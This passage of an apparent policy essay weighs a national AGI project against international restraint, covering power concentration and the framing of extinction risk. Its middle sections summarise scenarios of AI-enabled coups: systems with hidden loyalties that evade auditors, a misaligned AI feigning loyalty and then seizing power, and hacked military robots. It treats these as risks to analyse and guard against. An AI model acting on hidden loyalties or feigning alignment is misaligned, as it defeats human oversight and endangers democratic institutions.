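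Both sides can cite examples from the Cold War. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which America offered while it had a monopoly on the atomic bomb. The first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles came in 1972, when the two countries were roughly equal. But the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after NATO had deployed comparable missiles in Europe. NATO had promised to limit its deployment if Moscow gave up its own missiles.

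Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore proposes that America threaten to throttle Chinese AI development, then give up that threat in exchange for limits on both countries. This proposal keeps the most plausible part of the hawks' argument, that China needs a reason to negotiate, without requiring America to win the AI race first or speed up its own companies.

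The threat could backfire if Chinese leaders thought America would keep the controls even after China agreed to slow down. American politicians have described the controls as a way to stay ahead, so Beijing has some reason to doubt that America would lift them in exchange for a slowdown. Congress could also stop a president from relaxing them. Salib's plan would probably need to proceed in small steps, with America easing some controls each time inspectors confirmed that China had met its obligations.

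The United States could also try to reassure China before any treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals. It notes that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they saw American AI as a severe enough threat, even if they overestimated how much it could shift the balance of power. Amodei's three-step plan, in which democracies agree on limits among themselves and then approach authoritarian governments, might provide some of this reassurance, because China could see American companies accept real limits before it had to accept any. Supporters of racing would object that China could use the delay to catch up, so the United States might be willing to go first only while it had some lead to spare.

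## Concentration of power in a national project

Most supporters of racing want America to lead because it is a democracy. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic America would be better than one led by China or Russia. But they doubt that America would stay democratic if it won. Their argument has four steps:

1. An ASI that could defeat any other state could also defeat any opponent at home.
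2. A national project would put that ASI in the hands of a few people.
3. Secrecy and haste would weaken the courts, legislators and journalists who might restrain them.
4. Winning the race could therefore end the democracy that the winners set out to defend.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* illustrates the first step with a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first ASI and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The ASI could defeat troops sent by the president to capture the data centres, and DARPA could refuse an order from Congress to hand over the system.

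One objection is that the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and nobody used them to take over the government. But a would-be dictator would still have needed soldiers, police and officials who were willing to obey him, because an atomic bomb can't police a city. The first step therefore requires both a decisive military advantage and AI that can replace the people a ruler depends on. Aschenbrenner already expects such AI, since he fears that a dictator's robotic forces would never refuse an order, and the same might be true of an American president's.

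On the second step, Katzke and Futerman expect control to fall to either a single company, the project's leader, or one part of the national security establishment. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials. That would give senators a say in who runs it, but much less control over what those officials do once confirmed.

The original Manhattan Project shows how secrecy can weaken a legislature. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into wartime waste, agreed to stop asking about a huge plant in Washington State after the secretary of war told him it was secret. He got a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president. Democracy survived, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. But the leaders of an ASI project might eventually be able to do without the money from Congress and the many thousands of workers that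 the Army had always needed.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries that securitization could leave frontier AI under the control of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He still thinks governments should take the security risks seriously, but he proposes dividing authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outsiders. The government is far from dividing authority this way. For example, Congress had no chance to review the June 2026 order against Fable 5 beforehand.

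### Can anyone limit the power of ASI?

Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh for the view that ASI may be incompatible with democracy. Inoguchi (2008), in *Bounding Power*, praised Deudney's earlier book on how republics restrain power as a "masterly contribution" to the revival of classical political theory. The republican tradition tries to protect the public by ensuring that no ruler can act alone. *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites Polybius, who thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could check one another.

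Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI would be so powerful that no limit on it seems credible. The best outcome might then be "enlightened despotism", in which everyone depends on the goodwill and competence of whoever controls the system.

This conclusion is too strong if more than one group has ASI. If Congress, the courts and several companies had systems of similar strength, each could resist the others, much as Polybius described. The argument is strongest against a project that keeps its best systems to itself. Even then, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe without an explanation of how the power would become harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail.

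### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most detailed explanation of how AI could concentrate power. It starts from the fact that even dictators need other people's cooperation. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

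Advanced AI could remove this protection in several ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could make AI systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to him. A few people could also keep the strongest AI to themselves, along with its skills in hacking, weapons design and political strategy. The table lists the routes to a coup that Forethought considers most important and some of the safeguards it proposes.

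| Route | How it might work | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military robots obey both the law and the president, and nobody has specified which comes first | Divide control of the robots among many officers, or require several officials to approve orders |
| Secret loyalties | The head of an AI project builds hidden loyalty into systems that the armed forces later use | Outside audits, and military AI from several independent developers |
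| Hacking | Officials with the best hacking AI take over military robots that share the same weaknesses | Use that AI to protect critical systems first, while several groups monitor it |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories make an army of drones, with no human workers to report it | Oversight of weapons research and of factories that could switch to weapons |
| Conventional takeover | A president uses AI to win elections, watch opponents and prosecute them selectively, then dissolves the legislature | Ban partisan uses of government AI, and share its strategic skills widely |

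In one of Forethought's scenarios, the US government moves all frontier AI development into a national project in 2030. Its head, a Dr Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he orders his systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside testers miss the hidden loyalty because the project's technology is far ahead of theirs. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves's combat robots surround the White House.

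Part of this story is easier to believe because researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their true goals until they can act on them. But according to Forethought, this deception was basic and easy to discover in 2025, and training it into a major system would have been hard to hide from colleagues. Methods for detecting secret loyalties will also improve. Reeves succeeds because he has no human colleagues left and his AI is much stronger than the auditors'.

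Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so a plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army. A coup might also succeed with a misaligned AI that only pretended to be loyal, and the AI could take power from the plotter later.

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability, and its scenarios are hypothetical. They do explain why correction might fail. Three of the four routes that use military AI depend on the armed forces having already deployed autonomous systems, so legislators could require strict tests before deployment. In a race, however, military leaders would have a strong reason to call the tests a dangerous delay.

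### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change, including in accountability, if Western governments merged all their AGI development.

| Risk | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Coups | Higher, because no rival has comparable AI or the expertise to expose secret loyalties | Lower but still serious, because company leaders or officials might try |
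| Theft of models | Fewer systems to guard and more government help, but a more tempting target | More systems to guard, though the government could provide or require strong security |
| Racing between companies | Much less, apart from rivalry between teams | More, though regulation could reduce it and companies might compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Unclear, since pooled computing power might widen the lead or prompt China to centralize too | Also unclear |
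| Accountability | A single body to oversee, but one close to the president and with few independent experts to question it | More independent experts, but more companies to oversee |

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralizing AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. One reason is that companies with rivals have to sell good models quickly, which gives everyone else some of the power the companies get from AI. A monopoly could promise to do the same, but a later leader could break that promise without losing any customers.

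Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal models from, but would give China, which is among the most capable thieves, a stronger reason to try. A single project might therefore be better at keeping models from terrorists than from China. This weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that the need for security alone justifies a government project.

The choice also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. The Forethought researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that merging the projects cut the chance of losing control by a quarter but raised the chance of a coup from 2% to 5%. The merger would then add three percentage points of coup risk. It would remove two points of loss-of-control risk if that risk started at 8%, and ten points if it started at 40%. Someone very worried about loss of control might therefore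 accept a larger risk of a coup.

Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, are much more worried about loss of control and consider human extinction the default result of building ASI soon. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, still rejects a national project. In its "US National Project" scenario, the government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development, races to build ASI and tries to use it to control AI development everywhere else.

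They rate this scenario as having a high risk of loss of control, war and "bad lock-in", such as a permanent global dictatorship, but a low risk of misuse. They rate a future with light regulation, similar to the present, as having a high risk of loss of control and misuse and a medium risk of war and bad lock-in. By their ratings, a national project would make misuse less likely but increase the danger of war and dictatorship. It wouldn't reduce the risk of loss of control much, because the government would still be rushing.

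Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail:

- America's lead is too small.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
- The project leads to war.
- Progress stalls because of limits in hardware or software.
- The AI is misaligned.
- ASI doesn't provide a decisive advantage.
- Governance fails.

If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each of the seven failures, and the failures were independent, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding them all. The real figures could be much better or worse.

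Their last category contains two nearly opposite failures. Someone might use AI to seize power, or leaders might be so afraid of abuse that they never use ASI at all. Strong checks make a power grab less likely but also make it more likely that ASI goes unused. People who don't want any government to dominate the world would hardly consider that a failure.

Barnett and Scher note that a national project could make AI development easier to halt, because fewer developers would be involved and the project could switch to building the technology to enforce a halt. They also admit that their preferred plan, an international halt, has a medium risk of bad lock-in, because central control of computing power could help an authoritarian government. Critics of a national project therefore have to explain how their own plans would avoid concentrating power.

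Governments could also share a project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option, though most of the series is unfinished work that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

### Would private companies be safer?

Supporters of a national project can reply that power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies. Gibbons compares the heads of those companies to the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can each decide to release a model that criminals might later use to make biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure, though neither can kill millions of people in half an hour, as the president can.

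People inside the industry have had similar worries for years. Reason (2026) describes a 2017 memo in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI objected to a structure that would let Elon Musk "become a dictator" if he chose to. Rising costs might also leave only one or two leading companies, even without a national project.

The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't make a national project look much safer. The US government owns its nuclear weapons, but the president alone can decide to launch them. Gibbons cites polling in which most Americans were uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use them first. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. A national AI project could give the president similar authority over ASI, and he might not need officers to carry out his orders.

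Her comparison also fits misuse better than coups. A company that releases a model gives more people a dangerous ability, but someone planning a coup would want to keep the best model to himself.

A stronger reply is that governments are at least nominally accountable. Voters can remove a president, though not a company's chief executive, Congress can cut off funding, and courts can order officials to stop. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AGI might create either a "despotic Leviathan", a state with too much power over its citizens, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its legitimacy to private groups with AGI. If the second danger is greater, keeping the government out would be a mistake.

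The government can regulate companies without owning them. While the two are separate, companies have some power to resist an abusive president, and officials can restrain an ambitious chief executive. Merging them would remove much of this restraint. Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture might preserve some of it, provided the companies could refuse the government's requests in practice.

The government may also be better than companies at protecting models from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies might be unable to stop a determined foreign state without government help. This is a good argument for government help with security, but it supports government ownership less strongly.

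The domestic argument is weakest when the alternative is a Chinese victory. If an American victory had a 30% chance of ending democracy in America, while a Chinese victory was certain to produce a global dictatorship, America would still do better to win than to lose. Katzke and Futerman's argument gives a reason to value winning less, which helps the case for an agreement, but it does little to persuade someone who thinks no agreement is possible.

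*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that America can beat China at frontier AI but not at centralization, because an authoritarian state already concentrates power and faces no domestic penalty for doing so. It adds that China can't copy American pluralism without losing control. The argument is doubtful as a general prediction, since the United States centralized its atomic bomb programme and succeeded very quickly. It works better as a warning about what America might give up to win.

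### Designing a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven safety features for a centralized project. Most of them address loss of control.

| Danger | What she proposes | How much it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Reports of dangerous capabilities, emergency pauses, a board with binding authority, audits and limits on automated research | Potentially a lot, if leaders obey the rules |
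| Racing because of bad intelligence | A separate team to assess China's progress | Some, since its members wouldn't be building AGI themselves |
| War | Plans for a foreign threat, and research on verifying a treaty | Some, though the project could still provoke rivals |
| Theft of models | Heavy investment in security, and a plan for a theft | Some, but she gives few details on prevention |
| Coups | An emergency plan for a power grab inside the project | Very little once the plotters control ASI |

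Under her design, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A civilian board of technical experts would make the final decision. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from the same party. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, but Congress would make the AGI board's decisions binding.

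Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would require the technical team to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the next step was safe enough, before the project trained a new model, used it internally or gave it more access. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. She admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a system much more advanced than those of 2025, so the rules would probably lead to pauses. A government that had promised to beat China would be tempted to weaken the rules.

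She says concentration of power is beyond the scope of her report. To keep the board from becoming too powerful, she limits it to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of AI to other officials. The board could therefore approve a safe and obedient system that a president later used against his opponents. Her emergency plan for an internal coup might include a shutdown or military intervention, but soldiers might not be able to stop someone who already controlled the military's AI.

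Forethought's conditions address coups more directly. Forethought prefers public-private partnerships to nationalization and wants several organizations to sell access to the project's models. Congress, the courts and, ideally, allied countries would oversee the project, and no official could make too many decisions alone. Forethought's earlier analysis describes a more limited project that would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share with private companies models that are nearly as good as its best.

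Katzke and Futerman want ASI to follow moral or constitutional principles even when its operators tell it not to, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Forethought explains why that is difficult. If the system follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people have too much power. If it always defers to a court, the judges could stage a coup. If it interprets the rules itself, someone might exploit a loophole. Forethought's most confident advice is to test both the rules and the systems on a huge number of difficult cases in advance.

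Forethought had earlier asked a question that applies to all these designs, which is what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enough power. Its best answer is to establish the checks early, so that other powerful people would notice and resist attempts to remove them, and many potential plotters would never get an easy opportunity. This seems reasonable if AI improves gradually, but during an intelligence explosion Congress and the courts might have only weeks to react.

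### The nationalization debate of 2026

In 2026, some people began to argue for public control of AI companies for reasons largely unrelated to China. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. The Trump administration reportedly held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about buying stock or sharing profits.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go much further, arguing in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. He wrote the piece partly because readers had mistaken an earlier column for a call for a bailout. One of them pointed out that France paid large sums to industry when it nationalized companies in the 1980s.

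Ackerman's case rests on distrust of the owners, whom he calls "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers". He cites the OpenAI board's complaint that Altman was not consistently candid, and he thinks the companies may be building an extinction machine, committing fraud or both. He also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that by his account would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He treats this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is an unfair reading of a threshold for government action, but it's reasonable to ask why a company should help choose the number.

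He would use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the law might let the government monopolize the computing power needed for frontier AI, though experts dispute whether this would work in practice. Seizing the companies without payment would be even harder. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952.

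The larger problem is who would control the companies under public ownership. Ackerman objects that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State", but the law he wants to use gives power mainly to the president. If the president and a few officials had exclusive access to the best models, that would create one of the dangers Forethought describes. Ackerman gives good reasons to distrust the present owners, but these don't show that the government would be safer.

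Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and "soft" versions such as public shareholdings. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition reveals which ideas work, while government control would require officials to choose which companies, technical methods and uses to support. He also warns about the effects on free speech and other freedoms. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply generally.

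Thierer's argument about innovation won't persuade people who think AI is already improving too fast. Some of them would welcome a bureaucratic government project if it really were slow. His concern about freedom is closer to Katzke and Futerman's, but even with competition, one company could pull far ahead of the others.

Even a public shareholding in AI companies could weaken democracy. Forethought compares AI revenue to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or mineral money become less accountable because they need less from taxpayers. A half share in the companies could spread their profits much more widely. But if those profits paid for most of the government's work, officials would have less reason to listen to citizens and a strong financial reason not to slow the companies down.

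## Using security language to argue for restraint

Ackerman first called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a column that described AI as a weapon of mass destruction. Many critics of racing take a similar view of the danger, but they want to slow AI down instead of handing it to the government. They object when Aschenbrenner presents AI as a matter of national survival that calls for exceptional measures. But a warning about human extinction is also a claim about survival, and people often use it to argue for exceptional measures too, such as a moratorium.

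Futerman's argument doesn't rule out extinction warnings, because he never objected to all security language. He wants governments to protect humanity instead of the nation. Wæver's objection is broader: he thinks any claim about survival tends to override ordinary trade-offs. Anyone who uses his arguments against Aschenbrenner has to explain why they don't also apply to extinction warnings.

### Extinction warnings as securitizing moves

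The best-known warning is the Statement on AI Risk, a 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023. It put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, and two of the most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as signatories. Amodei also signed.

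The table compares the Statement with a typical call for a moratorium and with Aschenbrenner's essays.

| | Statement on AI Risk | Call for a moratorium | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Scientists and heads of AI companies | Safety researchers and campaigners | A former OpenAI researcher |
| Threat | AI | AI, and the race to build it | Mainly China getting superintelligence first |
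| Referent object | Humanity | Humanity | America and the "free world" |
| Remedy | None specified | A halt enforced by governments | A government-led race |
| Audience | Anyone who will listen | Governments, above all the great powers | American officials |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Statement as threat-based macrosecuritization, partly because it compares AI to nuclear war, a threat that has led governments to take exceptional measures before. But a full securitizing move also needs a way out of the threat, and the signatories didn't offer one. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the stated aim in the preamble was to "open up discussion". In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers said they hoped the Statement would make the subject more acceptable in public debate.

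Leaving out the remedy probably helped the Statement attract signatures, since people who wanted a ban and people who were building the technology could both sign. It also meant that someone could accept every word of the Statement and conclude that America needed an AGI Manhattan Project.

Calls for a moratorium are harder to use in this way because they specify what should happen. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. *Taking control* (2023) argues that world leaders had a "fleeting window of opportunity" while AI was impressive enough to prompt action but not yet able to cause extinction. It gives no date for this window, so nobody can say for certain whether it has closed.

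An extinction warning doesn't have to lead to emergency measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also examined three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" but asked for research and a "prudent international governance regime". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly starts from the danger of catastrophe and argues that states have an obligation under international law to regulate AI.

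Extinction warnings also differ from national security claims in ways that favour restraint. If AI is the threat, Chinese restraint makes Americans safer, and an American accident endangers China. Those giving the warning usually want limits on their own country's companies too. On the other hand, humanity has no army or ministry to act for it and no human enemy. Buzan and Wæver think states and civilizations last longer as objects of security partly because facing a clear rival strengthens their sense of identity. This gives Aschenbrenner a rhetorical advantage whether or not he is right.

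Critics of racing have responded to this disadvantage by arguing that racing would make America less safe, asking governments to protect humanity as a whole, or trying to keep AI within ordinary regulation.

### Racing as a threat to America

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, gave the clearest example of the national security argument on 20 November 2024, just after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its AGI programme. He replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race" and that the proposed project was itself a growing threat to American national security.

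Tegmark (2024) argues in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a system or align its goals with human ones, and a race would leave no time to find out. America would therefore lose control of the AI, which might by then be running the country's nuclear and financial systems. Tegmark wants America to instead build powerful but controllable "Tool AI" for uses including industry, science and defence.

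This directly answers Kuiken's remark about preferring American democracy to the Chinese government. If Tegmark is right, neither government would control AGI. But he overstates the agreement among experts. The chief executives he cites had signed a statement about extinction risk, which doesn't commit them to thinking AGI is uncontrollable, and Amodei believes companies can build powerful AI safely. Tegmark also accused the Commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting AGI was almost certainly controllable, which probably didn't help him persuade the commissioners.

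Supporters of racing could borrow his argument in several ways:

- It depends on AGI being uncontrollable. Officials who came to believe that alignment was nearly solved could use the same concern for American security to justify a race.
- If AGI would threaten America wherever anyone built it, then a Chinese project is also a threat. That could lead to an agreement, but also to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*.
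- Tegmark says that Tool AI would reinforce American leadership. Officials could fund that part and ignore the rest. The Genesis Mission already looks rather like a Tool AI programme, and one of its aims is to speed up AI development.

The national security argument is safer when both countries face the same danger and the remedy doesn't depend on beating anyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears AI-designed bioweapons. It might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, or require stricter screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences. Officials would be acting to protect their own citizens, but people elsewhere would be safer too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that such national measures could be a first step towards international ones, because it is easier to get one government to act than many.

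### Speaking for humanity

Extinction warnings can also encourage people to build AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that the "doomer" writings that alarmed many activists also inspired Altman to found OpenAI. Someone convinced that superintelligence is coming, and that careless people would destroy the world with it, may decide to build it first. Coxon described many of his colleagues at Anthropic this way.

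The other danger is state control. In June 2026 David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said that labs that compare AI to nuclear weapons are inviting nationalization. Governments don't let private companies own nuclear weapons, so a chief executive who says his product is equally dangerous gives the state a reason to take it.

It doesn't automatically follow that the government should take control of AI. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations, which operate under strict licences. The Statement also compared AI to pandemics, and governments fought COVID-19 without nationalizing the vaccine makers. But some people, including Aschenbrenner and Ackerman, do draw that conclusion.

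Sacks has his own reasons to want less alarm. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported him saying that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". He seems to want neither nationalization nor much regulation. His prediction about nuclear comparisons could still be correct, and it gives people who make them a good reason to say whether they mean a licensing commission, an arms treaty or a weapons laboratory, since these would lead to very different futures.

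Hobson and Corry argue that a call to secure humanity gives power to whoever defines humanity and chooses the measures. They fear that this would be "a global security elite" acting through existing international hierarchies. The fear has some historical basis, since powerful countries have often justified violence in the name of civilization. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp similarly argue that existential risk researchers often speak of humanity as a whole while relying on values that most people don't share.

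Hobson and Corry also worry about combining the urgency of a threat with the breadth of a risk. An emergency against an invading army can end when the army leaves, but there is no obvious end to an emergency in which governments must prevent every condition that could lead to extinction. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads towards surveillance of the whole planet. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have a version of this problem, especially if training came to require only a small number of chips.

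Exceptional measures needn't be secret, though. The AI Futures Project's Plan A borrows the language of nuclear deterrence for its proposed regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", but it would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Supporters of restraint can ask for openness as part of the emergency response, which is much harder for people who want to keep secrets from China.

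Emergency language can also persuade individuals that ordinary rules no longer apply to them. Transformer's article discusses an attack by a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the AI race. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence. One attack is very little evidence of how often this will happen, but people who use emergency language have good reason to say explicitly which remedies they reject.

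### Keeping AI in ordinary regulation

Some critics would avoid extinction warnings altogether. The law professor Ryan Calo argues that they raise the status of the people closest to AI, suggest rules those people would find easy to follow, and distract from present harms. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the Statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

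Calo's suspicion about the companies fits only some of the evidence. The heads of the leading companies signed the Statement, but the word "safety" barely appeared in the companies' 2025 submissions to the White House.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply a similar criticism to both sides. They compared a text by MIRI with one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They conclude that people who stress existential risk push for centralized control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars see reform as futile. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer pragmatic regulation. But one text per group is a small sample, and MIRI is among the most pessimistic organizations in AI safety, so the study doesn't show that everyone who worries about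 extinction wants centralized control.

Supporters of a Manhattan Project can reuse very little of the argument for ordinary regulation, because making companies report test results or pay for the harm they cause doesn't require a secret national programme. The main weakness of ordinary regulation is that it might not deal with loss of control at all, since existing agencies tend to treat AI as one more example of what they already regulate.

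*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Guo and Zhang analysed official texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms appeared near "safety" more often than chance would predict. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China, where the word *anquan* means both safety and security. They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. The EU certifies products, the United States manages the performance of systems, and China supervises infrastructure and content.

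In each of the three places, none of the five terms most closely associated with safety is specifically about losing control of AI. The study examines only language, and its American texts include Biden's rescinded executive order. Still, it suggests that a researcher who asks for "AI safety rules" without further explanation may get rules about faulty products or offensive content. Normal politics can also produce no rules at all, which would suit people who want AI development to go faster.

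### *Keep the Future Human*

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, combines all three strategies. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Aguirre wants to prohibit that combination and build tools that lack at least one of these features. For example, he would allow a program that designs proteins very well but can do nothing else.

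Aguirre makes humanity the thing to protect when he calls superintelligence a "second species" that could replace people. He appeals to the nation when he says that trustworthy tools would be a source of defence and national power, while AGI would absorb power instead of granting it. His remedies come largely from ordinary regulation:

- Developers would measure and report the computing power they use.
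- The law would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train or run a model, with security features in the chips to help enforce the cap.
- Developers of systems that combine all three features would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Safer systems would get legal protection.
- Safety requirements would increase with the danger, and the most capable systems would need strong guarantees before anyone built them.

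This mixture has an advantage over the Statement because Aguirre specifies what governments should do about the threat. A reader who accepts his reasons but wants a Manhattan Project would have to reject his central proposal. He also says that humanity as a whole should decide whether to build superintelligence, and that large majorities of the public want slower and more careful development. That partly answers Cremer and Kemp, although people can want AI to slow down without agreeing on who should enforce the limits.

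The proposals could still help a government take control. Officials who can see and cap all large-scale computing could use the same powers to favour a national project. Aguirre writes that people should "take control of the AI development process" through their governments, a phrase that a supporter of nationalization could easily adopt. He would presumably oppose a national project, because he worries about giant companies merging with governments, but he can't choose who will use these powers later.

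Tools were also easier to distinguish from AGI in March 2025, when autonomy lagged behind the other two features. By September 2026, swarms of AI agents were attacking computer systems without being told to. A government adopting Aguirre's definition now might have to take existing products off the market, and would probably need much stronger reasons than in 2025.

### A strategy with two goals

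In September 2026 RAND proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy that is hard to place on either side of this debate, because it aims both to secure American geopolitical advantage and to ensure "humanity's survival with agency". According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND argues that nobody knows how the transition to superintelligence will go, so America should spend money now to keep its options open. It would invest in four areas: a society in which people and AI can coexist, the tools to monitor and verify AI development, national security institutions suited to AI, and the ability of citizens, companies and governments to respond to crises.

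RAND describes seven options, each of which makes sense under different conditions.

| Option | What America would do | When it would make most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress rivals | One country can gain and keep a decisive advantage |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | Rivals can cooperate, and people can coexist with AI |
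| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, deploy in phases and report incidents | People can coexist with AI, but formal agreements are difficult |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above certain limits | Danger is close and rivals can agree to restraint |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Danger is close and America can suppress rivals |
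| Continuity of society | Build self-sufficient settlements protected against AI | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid improvement to produce safety | Slowing down is more dangerous than AI |

The same measures often serve both goals. Safety research, crisis plans and technology for verifying a treaty would make Americans and everyone else safer. The goals conflict when a measure would reduce the risk of extinction but end America's lead, or when trying to extend the lead would leave less time for safety. Naming both goals in a strategy doesn't settle which should take priority.

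*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an earlier RAND paper, avoided part of this problem. It also paired human agency with security, but it defined security as enough stability among competing countries. China could want that too, but it could hardly share the September version's goal of American advantage, so that version would be much less reassuring in Beijing.

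In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026), another RAND author, suggests how to rank the goals. She distinguishes a leader's special duties to citizens from the duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. She argues that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may favour their own country only within that limit. Suppose a fast programme has an 80% chance of preserving the American lead and a 10% risk of catastrophe, while a slower one has a 50% chance and a 4% risk. A president who weighed the two goals against each other could choose either programme, but a 5% limit on the risk of catastrophe would allow only the slower one.

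Supporters of racing would reply that holding back also carries a risk, because China might build something worse. If they put that risk at 10%, every option might exceed the limit, and Cibralic's rule would no longer decide between them. Her approach is most useful when a government has at least one reasonably safe option, which is a good reason to create some in advance.

Keeping every option open may also be impossible. If America visibly prepared for dominance or for strikes on foreign programmes, China would have less reason to trust it in co-development or a moratorium. The best test of "Freedom of Action" would be how a government spent the money. An administration that cited RAND while modernizing its military and neglecting verification would be racing, even if it described its strategy in more careful terms. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy already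 resembles acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

### Does security language help?

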